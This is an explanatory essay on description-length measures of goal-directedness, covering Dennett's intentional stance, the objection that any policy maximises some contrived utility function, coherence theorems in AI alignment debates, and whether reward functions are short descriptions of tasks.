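# Description-Length Measures of Goal-Directedness and the Triviality Objection

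## Policies, utility functions, planners and description length

Description-length measures of goal-directedness are proposals from philosophy and computer science for measuring how far a system's behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal. They treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that "it is pursuing this goal, and choosing its actions in this way" is a short and accurate description of what it does. Most of the work takes the goal to be a utility function, which scores outcomes. The description must be short because every behaviour, even a random one, maximises some utility function, so saying only that a system maximises one rules out no behaviour.

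Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays Go. Someone could hold that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path without the wanting. For the thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program is the neural network that picks moves in DeepMind's AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. (The one line does lean on the rules of Go and on some procedure that turns the wish to win into good moves, and those have a length too.)

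### The intentional stance and real patterns

Much of this goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will further its goals given its beliefs. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system, and holds that there is nothing more to being a believer. A system qualifies "whatever its innards", he writes in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). MacDermott,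 Fox and colleagues (2024) explicitly base their measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* on this view. They want a measure because goal-directedness is central to many worries about harm from AI.

Usefulness for prediction is a loose standard. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tightened it into a count of bits. He used a set of black-and-white pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed every picture as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, with some random noise added. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the exceptions. If noise has flipped nine dots, and identifying a dot takes about ten bits, the list takes about 90 bits and the whole message is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot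 map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

One obvious way to cheat is to label the pictures A to F and send only the letter "F". Dennett replies that a description has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names up to 900 bits long. A utility function tailored to one behaviour can work much like the letter "F".

Dennett then extended the argument to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. Predicting its behavior cell by cell means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knows what it is can instead work out White's best move and predict that the computer will play it. That prediction is riskier, since the chess program may play badly, but it takes far less computation.

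### Environments, policies and goals

To state this mathematically, we need a world for the system to act in. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a partially observed process, the agent receives observations that may leave it unsure of the state. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on but doesn't know its own position.

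A walker moves on a grid of ten rows and ten columns. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put if the outer wall blocks the move. The states are the 100 cells and the actions are the four moves.

A history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state or history the system may face. Many policies depend only on the current state. On the grid, a deterministic policy of that kind is a table with one arrow in each of the 100 cells.

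A reward function R gives a score at each step. A utility function U scores outcomes, states or whole histories. A discounted sum usually links the two, U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Which behaviour the scores can favour depends on what they take as input. If they depend only on states, they cannot favour "up" over "left" in the top left corner of the grid, because both actions leave the walker where it is. A reward on state-action pairs can, for example by giving "up" 1 point and "left" none. But it must give the same action in the same cell the same score on a first visit as on a second. It also cannot express requirements in which the merit of an action depends on behaviour elsewhere, a kind of failure that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

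Suppose an agent must pass through two junctions and turn the same way at both, whether left or right. If a reward on state-action pairs gave the maximum to both "always left" and "always right", then left and right would each be a best action at each junction, so turning left at one and right at the other would also earn the maximum. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem because its value can depend on whether the two turns agreed.

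The boundary between states and histories is partly the modeller's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that their framework of states and actions also covers dependence on the past, because the state can include the whole history. But this can make a rule much larger. For ten moves on the grid from a fixed starting cell, a rule that may depend on the entire history needs 349,525 entries, one for each history, while a rule that depends only on the current cell needs at most 100. Orseau and colleagues define their utility functions over histories, but in their own gridworld experiments they replace the history with the row and column of the moving object.

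A utility function alone predicts nothing, because something has to turn it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call that something a planner: a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The definition extends directly to utility functions. The ideal planner returns a policy with the highest expected utility, but a planner need not be rational, and one of their examples always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Two imperfect planners are common in this literature:

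- An epsilon-greedy planner takes a best action except for a fixed share ε of random errors.
- A soft-optimal planner, also called Boltzmann-rational, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected utility of taking that action. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as the rationality parameter β grows it approaches the ideal planner.

### Counting bits

Measuring length in bits requires a code. On the grid, the obvious code labels the four moves 00, 01, 10 and 11 and lists the policy's move for each cell. With one hundred cells at 2 bits each, an arbitrary deterministic policy takes 200 bits. There are 2²⁰⁰ such policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

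The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. Few objects have such short descriptions. There are fewer than 2¹⁸⁰ descriptions shorter than 180 bits, so fewer than one grid policy in a million can have one. This holds for any code fixed before seeing the policy. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, points out that anyone who has already seen the data can design a code in which the observed sequence is simply "1", as with the letter "F" earlier.

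K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler, and the same argument holds with the languages swapped. By the invariance theorem, K(x) differs between any two universal languages by at most a constant C that does not depend on x.

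The constant C may hardly matter for an object of many millions of bits, but it can outweigh everything else for a 200-bit policy. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a statement such as "K(a) = b", about a single object, is "not very meaningful". C also has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language contrived to encode one favoured pair of planner and reward function as the single symbol "0" and every other pair as an extremely long code. Excluding such languages as unreasonable would require a criterion for what makes a language reasonable, and they say that finding one is a long-standing open problem.

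K also has two practical drawbacks. First, no program computes it. One can find shorter and shorter descriptions of x but cannot, in general, tell how close the latest is to the shortest, so working measures use narrower codes whose lengths can be calculated. Second, K counts a program's length but not its running time. It therefore leaves out much of what the intentional stance saves in the Game of Life, which is the work of applying a tiny rule to the cells trillions of times.

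Probabilities supply code lengths of their own. An event of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, and the reason is a kind of budget. If a reader is to tell where each codeword ends without separators, a one-bit codeword uses up half of the available space, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a codeword of k bits 2⁻ᵏ of it. On average the messages are shortest if each event gets a share of the space equal to its probability. Four equally likely moves then cost 2 bits each, as before. If a model gives the walker's actual move a 97 per cent chance, naming that move costs about 0.04 bits, while a move to which the model gave 1 per cent costs about 6.6. (Fractions of a bit make sense because one encodes long sequences together.)

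In Dennett's picture with 25 per cent noise, 225 of the 900 dots are wrong. Listing them one by one would take more than 2,200 bits, compared with 900 for the plain dot-by-dot map. A code that treats each dot as right with probability 3/4 needs only 0.81 bits a dot on average, or about 730 bits for the picture, plus a little for the pattern itself. At 50 per cent noise, this code needs a full bit a dot and saves nothing over the plain map.

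A description that first states a model and then the data's departures from it is a two-part code. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis, D the data, and L(D|H) the number of bits that the data still need once the reader has the hypothesis. Grünwald explains the trade-off with curves. Through any n points (with distinct horizontal positions) one can draw a polynomial of degree n − 1 that misses none of them, but writing down its coefficients uses up what the perfect fit saves. The best total usually comes from a fairly simple curve with some error. For goals, H is a planner together with a utility function and D is the behaviour, so the total is

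L(planner) + L(U) + L(behaviour | planner, U).

The last term is the residual, and it includes every move that the goal and the planner together fail to predict.

This sum gives a way to make a choice that Dennett left open. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some of that noise and makes few errors. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to declare either of them wrong. Under a two-part code, Brown's extra pattern is worth stating if it takes fewer bits than it saves in the residual. Jones can also argue that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, but the sum doesn't count that work.

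Bayesian statistics leads to the same total. The Solomonoff prior gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered. Multiplying this weight by P(D|H), the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and converting the product into bits gives ℓ + log₂(1/P(D|H)), a two-part code length. Adding up the weights of all the programs that print a string x changes little. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) records that the sum corresponds to a code length equal, up to a constant, to the prefix complexity of x, the version of complexity in which no program is the beginning of another. Comparing description lengths is therefore nearly the same as comparing probabilities under this prior, and authors in the field move freely between the two.

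A few of the 2²⁰⁰ policies on the grid can be described in far fewer than 200 bits. One is "Always go up", which doesn't mention a goal. Another is "Take a shortest path to the cell in row 3, column 7", with a fixed rule for ties, which does. When does naming a goal shorten the description of a system's behavior? And does the saving make goal-directedness a substantive property, one that the system might have lacked?

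## The objection that every policy maximises some utility function

The triviality objection is that calling a system a utility maximiser gives us no information about it, because one can always use the system's policy to construct a utility function which that policy maximises. Such a function is contrived, but it still meets the definition of a utility function.

### Contrived utility functions

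Any deterministic policy π maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π always scores 1, the maximum, however the environment responds. A policy with some chance of departing from π has an expected score below 1, so π is the only optimal policy, apart from those that differ from it only in situations that never arise. The proof assumes nothing else about π, so it applies both to a sensible route across the grid and to a hundred arrows drawn at random.

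A common variant gives a point for every step where the action matches π. This works if the process runs forever or for a fixed number of steps, but it can fail if some actions end the process early. Suppose π walks into a pit on its third move, ending the process with three points. A policy that avoids the pit on that move and then copies π loses one point but may collect many more. Giving no points after the first departure from π fixes this.

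Armstrong and Mindermann use a reward on single steps and a short-sighted planner. The reward is

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Together they return π. The pit causes no trouble here, since this planner never gives up a point now for more points later.

On the ten-by-ten grid, R_π is a table of 400 entries, one for each cell and move, with a single 1 among the four entries for each cell. A short program can convert either the table or the policy into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a constant. For an arbitrary policy, each takes about 200 bits to describe. In a two-part code, describing R_π takes as many bits as it saves by reducing the residual to zero.

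Every policy maximises the constant utility function, which gives every history the same score. This function is about as short as a function can be, so a limit on the length of the utility function would not exclude it. But knowing that the walker maximises a constant does not help predict its behaviour, and specifying its policy still takes 200 bits. To exclude this case, one has to count these residual bits as well as the length of the function, or require that the policy be strictly better than the alternatives.

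Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the contrivance can also sit in the system's beliefs. A system that doesn't know how its environment works needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the ways it might work. Let the utility function be something ordinary, such as one point for each day that the system survives. Then let the prior hold that any action other than the one π prescribes leads to disaster. Given those beliefs, π is the best policy, and the utility function is short and natural. All the bits that describe the behaviour have moved into the prior. (Kosoy's own measure of goal-directed intelligence therefore charges for the prior as well as the utility function.)

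### Coin flips and states

The result is weaker for policies that randomise, which can be optimal but never the only optimal policy. Suppose that the walker, on reaching a certain cell, tosses a fair coin to choose between "up" and "right". Its expected utility is the average of what it would get from each move. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two values, and equals it only if they are the same. So if tossing the coin is optimal, going up is optimal too.

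The contrived function has the same limit. To guarantee the coin-tosser a score of 1, it must give 1 to histories with "up" and to those with "right", so it cannot favour tossing a coin over simply picking one of the two actions. If a policy gives every action some probability in every situation, the contrived function must give 1 to every history, which makes it the constant function.

Whether a policy counts as random depends partly on the modeller's choices. If the modeller includes the result of a coin flip among the system's observations, then "go up on heads and right on tails" is a deterministic rule, and a utility function over histories can make it uniquely optimal.

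The objection loses much more of its force if the utility function may depend only on states. Suppose a world has four states, A, B, C and D. From either A or D, the system can move to B or C, where it then stays forever. Let R be the reward for being in a state. Moving from A to B is strictly best only if R(B) > R(C), and moving from D to C is strictly best only if R(C) > R(B). No reward function on states satisfies both conditions, so none makes the policy "A to B, D to C" strictly best. Setting R(B) = R(C) makes that policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. A utility function over histories can make the policy strictly best by assigning 1 to "A, then B" and "D, then C" and 0 to all other histories.

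The same clash can occur between any two cells that touch at a corner, because they have two neighbours in common. If one cell's arrow points to the first of these neighbours and the other cell's arrow points to the second, no reward on cells alone can make both arrows strictly best. In a table of random arrows, any such pair of cells clashes with probability 1/8. The grid can be divided into 50 separate pairs of this kind, and the chance that none of them clashes is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 800. So at most about one random policy in 800 is strictly optimal for some reward on cells, whereas every policy is strictly optimal for some reward that can also depend on the move.

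*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* depends on this kind of restriction, since it assigns reward only to the final state. If we could also choose the rewards at earlier steps freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its actions enough to outweigh anything that comes later. The paper's general lesson is that coherence is a non-trivial requirement for optimisation "at a distance", where the outcomes that matter to the system are some way off in time.

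There are at least two ways around the restriction. One is to include memory in the state, so that "B, reached from A" and "B, reached from D" are different states, and likewise for C. The four-state counterexample then disappears. The other, due to Kosoy, is to attribute false beliefs to the system. If it believes that going from A to C, or from D to B, will drop it into a pit, it has reason to go from A to B and from D to C. Limiting utility to states therefore helps only if one also fixes what counts as a state and what the system believes about its actions.

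### What the coherence theorems assume

Although utility maximisation can be this empty, people thought it was a substantial property mainly because of a family of results often called coherence theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns a system's preferences over lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of one outcome and a 50 per cent chance of another. It shows that if these preferences meet four conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome such that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The preferences must rank any two lotteries (completeness), they must not run in a circle (transitivity), small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference (continuity), and mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which of them the system prefers (independence).

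People usually defend transitivity by arguing that someone with circular preferences can be made to lose money. In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Broome gave the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. A travel agent could apparently charge him a small fee for each swap and lead him round the circle until his money runs out.

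Maurice can defend his choices by distinguishing staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. There are then four outcomes, which he ranks consistently from best to worst: home with a clear conscience, Rome, the mountains, and home as a coward. This defence seems fair enough for Maurice, but anyone can defend any choices in the same way. An option chosen on Monday always differs in some respect from the same option chosen on Tuesday, or from the same option offered alongside something else. If all such differences count, the rule against circular preferences excludes no possible behaviour.

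Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An airline that claimed to have pumped money out of the traveller would be wrong, because people do want to visit Paris for a while and then come home.

Broome's own solution was to treat two outcomes as distinct only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the day of the week normally would not. Consistency is then no longer purely formal, because judging whether Maurice is consistent requires a view about which things are worth caring about. The problem Broome was addressing is most extreme for utility functions over histories, since every difference between two histories counts as a difference between outcomes.

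This also explains why sensible people seem to contradict each other about human beings. Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, an article on a site about mathematics and AI alignment, points to famous experiments as evidence that humans can't be viewed as expected-utility agents. How can that be, if every behaviour maximises something? Consider the Allais paradox, one of the classic problems in this area. Many people prefer a sure million pounds to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Writing u for the utility of each sum in millions, the first choice requires

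0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the opposite. So no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. But "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is arguably a worse outcome than plain "nothing", and if one lists the two separately the contradiction goes away. The experiments count against utility maximisation only once someone has fixed the list of outcomes.

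The theorem allows outcomes to be either snapshots of the world at one moment or complete histories. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, describes the theorem as a way of writing down a choice procedure compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so listing which member of each pair a system would pick takes 45 bits. If the picks are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the same information in about 22 bits. With lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many choices to list, but ten utilities determine them all. Those utilities can be any numbers, however. If the outcomes are the 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves on the grid, there are 1,048,576 utilities, and the theorem does not require them to follow any pattern.

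The conditions are even weaker in a deterministic world. Because there are no lotteries to compare, they require little more than a consistent ranking, and an observer who has watched a system produce one history can always rank that history first.

### Shah's argument and the twitching robot

In 2018 Shah turned all this against a popular argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The argument starts from the idea that a very capable system won't run in circles, or at least not in any way that humans could notice, since it would have noticed first. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* concludes that such a system will probably look to us as if it had a consistent utility function and probabilistic beliefs. From there it seems a short step to a machine that relentlessly pursues a goal. Shah's case against that step runs as follows:

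1. Coherence theorems give us reason to think that a highly capable system will look like an expected-utility maximiser.
2. Every behaviour looks like that of an expected-utility maximiser, for some utility function over histories.
3. Not every behaviour is goal-directed.
4. So the fact that a system looks like an expected-utility maximiser does not imply that it is goal-directed.

The third premise rests on examples, and the best known is a robot that just twitches, such as a random number generator wired to a set of motors. A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible would have a reason to protect its motors and stock up on spare parts, and Shah agrees that it could be dangerous. The random twitcher does none of this. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and its contrived utility function turns out to assign maximum utility to breaking down at that moment. Nobody can exploit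 it with a series of bad trades either, because there is nothing it would trade for.

Shah gives no formal definition of "goal-directed". In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he suggests that an agent intuitively has a goal if it searches over actions and picks the one that does best on some measure of goodness. He makes an exception for an agent that picks actions whose names begin with the letter "A". That agent does maximise a measure, but it still seems odd to say that it is trying to achieve something.

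The four steps are valid, and the main critics accept them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by a research group that studies the future of AI, also acknowledges that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. The dispute is over how much this matters.

Shah thinks that people may well build goal-directed systems, for instance because they want things done, but this is a claim about people, not a consequence of a theorem. He also expects a system that contains an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. A written function must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. This reasoning is close to the idea behind the description-length measures.

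The same point affects another common worry, that even a slightly wrong utility function will lead to catastrophe. Suppose the function is a giant list of histories marked 1 or 0, and the only error is a 1 for a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst that can result is a sore toe. The worry makes sense for errors about some broad feature of the world, such as whether people's experiences are real, so it applies only to utility functions of a rather special kind.

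Some readers replied that nobody had utility functions over histories in mind. In the usual examples the system cares about how the world ends up, and a utility function over states can't account for every behaviour, as the four-state example shows. Shah answered that preferences over states may be a good assumption, but that it needs a separate justification because the theorem applies equally well to histories. He also doubted that restricting the utility function to states is enough. A sufficiently detailed snapshot of the world contains traces of most of what happened before, so the states would have to be coarse and list only the features that people care about.

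The way a system was trained can, however, give us good reason to expect it to care about outcomes. If a training process grades a system on results that come much later, it will tend to produce systems that bring about those results and to weed out pointless detours. A preference for one exact sequence of movements would not survive such training unless the sequence happened to score well. This reasoning depends on the training, so it wouldn't apply to the random number generator.

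### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that a coherent system could in principle do anything, but denies that coherence therefore has no bearing on what we should expect. Shah's argument is about what follows logically from coherence, whereas we want to know which behaviours are likely. The second premise shows only that coherence never lowers the probability of a behaviour to zero.

One might answer that it doesn't move the probabilities at all, because if every behaviour is already coherent, no system has anything to correct. Grace replies that coherence is a relation between a system's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. An outsider may be able to invent preferences that would make the behaviour coherent, but the system needn't have those preferences.

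She describes an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym. It accepts a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership with no mornings. Many utility functions make this sequence ideal, such as one that assigns value to accepting offers. But if the mechanisms behind the assistant's choices favour both better memberships and saving money, and only weigh the two differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards. This gives both the assistant and its makers a reason to change how it chooses, and rivals without this fault may outcompete it.

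The idea of a machine's "actual preferences" can sound mysterious to someone used to inferring preferences from behaviour. To clarify it, Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars are doing the same thing from the outside, but it would be reasonable to bet that the second will drive off sooner.

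Grace offers guesses about how becoming more coherent would change a system's goals. A creature that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to end up craving one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or wanting something unrelated to balls. A system that sometimes pushes for a thing and sometimes against it wastes effort, like a company that keeps rotating through three chief executives with different plans. Becoming more coherent would therefore tend to leave a system wanting roughly what it wanted before and pursuing it more effectively.

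Grace says she doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and she points out that it has failed to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments also don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, so a random number generator with motors is under no pressure of its own to become anything else. A system that really does value red balls more on Tuesdays is under no such pressure either, because its preferences don't conflict with each other. Grace's argument gives a reason to expect fewer twitching robots among systems that started out with ordinary preferences, which is useful if most advanced AI systems start out that way, but it doesn't provide a test of whether a given system did.

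Richard Ngo, who also writes about AI risk, raised roughly this problem in reply to Grace. Because Shah had shown that "behaves like an expected-utility maximiser" applies to everything, Ngo thought the missing piece was an account of what it would mean for a real system to be a maximiser, rather than a better estimate of how likely systems are to become one. He compared utilities to the health points of characters in a game. Health points might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers, because the concept isn't defined at the level of cells and tissues. Arbital has a similar warning against moving from "can be viewed as" a maximiser to "is" one, since a rational agent needn't have any internal machinery that resembles an expected-utility calculation.

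Ngo's complaint seems right as far as it goes. Grace concedes that it isn't clear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and suggests it may depend on whether the mechanism tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But that is very nearly a definition of having a goal, so her appeal to preferences still needs much of the account Ngo asked for.

### From possible to useful descriptions

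Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, tried to explain goal-directedness from the observer's position. He agreed with Shah that merely being able to model a system as a utility maximiser means nothing, and held that what matters is whether it is a good idea to model it that way.

Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. He notes that the choice of programming language changes program length by at most the usual additive constant. Two Python programs could predict the twitching robot. The first prints "twitch" repeatedly. The second contains a model of the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and selects the movement that does best under a function that gives 1 to the consequences of the robot's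 actual twitches and 0 to everything else. The second program is longer and predicts no better. A complicated pattern of twitches would make the first program longer, but the second would have to contain that pattern too.

The contrived function looks short in English only because the phrase "whatever the robot actually does" stands in for a full description of the robot's behaviour. Someone who doesn't already know what the robot does can't use the phrase to predict anything. Fernandez compares it to explaining events by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

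He also uses "a good idea" in a second sense, which concerns the effort of prediction, as in Dennett's example of a chess computer in the Game of Life. The two senses can favour different descriptions. A chess program's source code may be fairly short and predicts every move exactly, including the mistakes, so it could easily give the shorter description of the moves even though predicting them from the goal takes less effort.

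Shah replied that he had considered a similar notion of goal-directedness, and that it proves too much as an argument about danger. Many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is trying to do something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. A mouse should count as goal-directed on any sensible definition, and mice aren't dangerous either. The laptop example counts against the version of the definition that depends on the observer's abilities. It is a weaker objection to the version based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what a particular laptop owner understands. The mouse example isn't an objection to a measure of goal-directedness itself, because that isn't supposed to measure danger.

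A commenter on the same post made the more practical objection that testing whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser requires working out its behaviour and comparing it with what many different maximisers would do. Anyone who can work out the system's behaviour can check directly whether it will deceive anybody. This is a fair point about systems that don't exist yet, but it is weaker for systems that can already be observed, because a goal inferred from their past behaviour might help predict what they do in new situations.

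In her review of Shah's post, Kosoy took a position close to Fernandez's. She accepted the core claim that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour and that utility maximisation is vacuous without further limits. But she thought Shah had reversed the original argument. On her reading, its defenders meant that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model it, which leaves open which agents are goal-directed. She thought the right response was to look for better assumptions, and suggested requiring both the utility function and the prior to have short descriptions. Taking the intentional stance towards a system would then be worthwhile only if it compressed the system's behaviour.

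### What one could add

Utility maximisation on its own excludes no policy, so a measure of goal-directedness has to add some structure. Proposals so far include restricting what the utility function may depend on, penalising its complexity, and examining the system's internals.

A restriction is easy to state and can be very strong, as the 1-in-800 figure for the grid shows. MacDermott and colleagues take up the option of leaving the system's own actions off the list of target variables, the features of the world that a candidate utility function may mention. But someone has to choose how detailed the list is, and too fine a list lets the contrived functions back in, while too coarse a list can leave out real goals. A chess player who wants to win without cheating, for example, cares about more than the final position. Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart has the same difficulty, and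 to deal with it he needed a theory of what it is rational to care about.

With a complexity penalty, no utility function has to be banned in advance. R_π remains available for every π, but its description is as long as that of the policy it was meant to explain. The penalty must also cover the prior and the residual, because otherwise Kosoy's disaster beliefs and the constant utility function would go unpenalised. It also has the weaknesses of description length, including the constant that depends on the coding language.

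Grace's example of the two cars calls for looking inside a system, which could separate systems whose behaviour is indistinguishable. It would also mean giving up Dennett's view that a system's internals don't matter. The agent that picks actions beginning with "A" shows that even finding an explicit maximiser inside might not settle whether a system is goal-directed. Economists who test whether people's purchases fit a utility function mostly have only the behaviour and a restricted list of goods to work with, and the description-length measures also rely mainly on behaviour.

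Those measures depend heavily on ordinary goals having short descriptions. A complexity penalty can separate "reach row 3, column 7" from R_π only because the first takes a few bits to describe and the second takes about 200. If the goals of interesting systems took as many bits to describe as the policies that pursue them, the penalty would reject the real goals along with the contrived ones.

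## Reward functions as short descriptions of tasks

People who train robots have long assumed that goals have short descriptions. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm is given an environment and some behaviour in it, and searches for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to work out what a natural system is optimising.

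The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeats the phrase but calls it a "presupposition" of the whole field of reinforcement learning, and offers little argument for it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still list it as a presupposition, without the word "robust". Succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate properties, and a reward function can do well on one and badly on another.

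### Transfer and robustness

The claim that rewards transfer to new situations is the easiest to defend. Suppose the walker on the ten-by-ten grid is heading for row 3, column 7, and someone builds a wall across its usual route. The old table of arrows sends it into the wall, where it stays. The reward "one point for reaching row 3, column 7" still describes the task, and a planner can use it to find a way round if someone supplies an up-to-date map and runs the planner again. Abbeel and Ng give a similar example from motorway driving, where copying an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time.

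Robustness is vaguer. If it means coping with disturbances, a fixed sequence of moves is fragile, because one slip puts every later move in the wrong place. A complete table of arrows copes perfectly well, since it has an arrow wherever the walker lands. (A table learned by watching someone is usually incomplete.)

The reward is less robust than the table to errors in the description itself. A wrong arrow in the table affects only one cell, but a single wrong binary digit in the reward can move the goal from row 3 (0011) to row 7 (0111). For a planner that always closes the vertical gap first, this changes about half of the arrows on the grid.

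### What a short reward leaves out

In a grid of 100 cells, a reward function that names one goal cell takes about 7 bits, while a table that lists one of four moves for each cell takes 200. This comparison understates the information needed to specify behavior through a reward, because deriving the table from those 7 bits also requires knowing what the moves do, how to plan, and how to break ties.

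One sentence is enough to describe what the moves do on the open grid, but a maze also requires a description of its walls. The grid has 180 borders between neighbouring cells, and each may or may not hold a wall, so an arbitrary pattern of walls takes 180 bits to describe. Adding the target brings the total to 187 bits, and describing the planner could easily use up the remaining 13.

Rewards save bits again when there are many tasks. Suppose the walker has a different target in the same maze every day for 100 days. A hundred tables of arrows take 20,000 bits. With rewards, the maze and the planner need describing only once, and the hundred targets add about 700 bits. So a reward gives a much shorter description than a policy mainly when the environment and the planner have already been described, or when many tasks share one description of them.

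Abbeel and Ng ran an experiment that shows how large the saving can be. Their grid had 128 rows and 128 columns, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward. A table of arrows for this grid takes 32,768 bits. On average only about six blocks carry a reward, so with ten bits for the size of each one, the whole reward function takes roughly 100 bits. (Rounding the rewards might change the best move in a few cells.)

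A program that inferred the reward came close to the expert's performance after seeing only a few of the expert's routes. A program that copied the expert's moves, and guessed in cells where it had not seen the expert, needed far more routes. Abbeel and Ng attribute the difference to the compact reward, which seems right. But they designed the world to have a compact reward, and they gave the program the locations of the blocks, the rules of movement and a planner. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn a short reward from little data when the task has one, but it doesn't show how often real tasks do.

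Their evidence about real behaviour is in a footnote, where they observe that simple reward functions are often enough to explain complicated behaviour. For example, the minimum-jerk principle explains how primates move their limbs by assuming they keep the motion as smooth as possible.

Other tasks seem harder to capture in a short reward function. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but they don't believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. In English the reward might just be "personal happiness", but this is hard to express as a function of lanes, speeds and distances. Similarly, "the peg is in the hole" is short only in a language that already has words for pegs and holes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even this task has a non-trivial reward function if the robot works from camera images.

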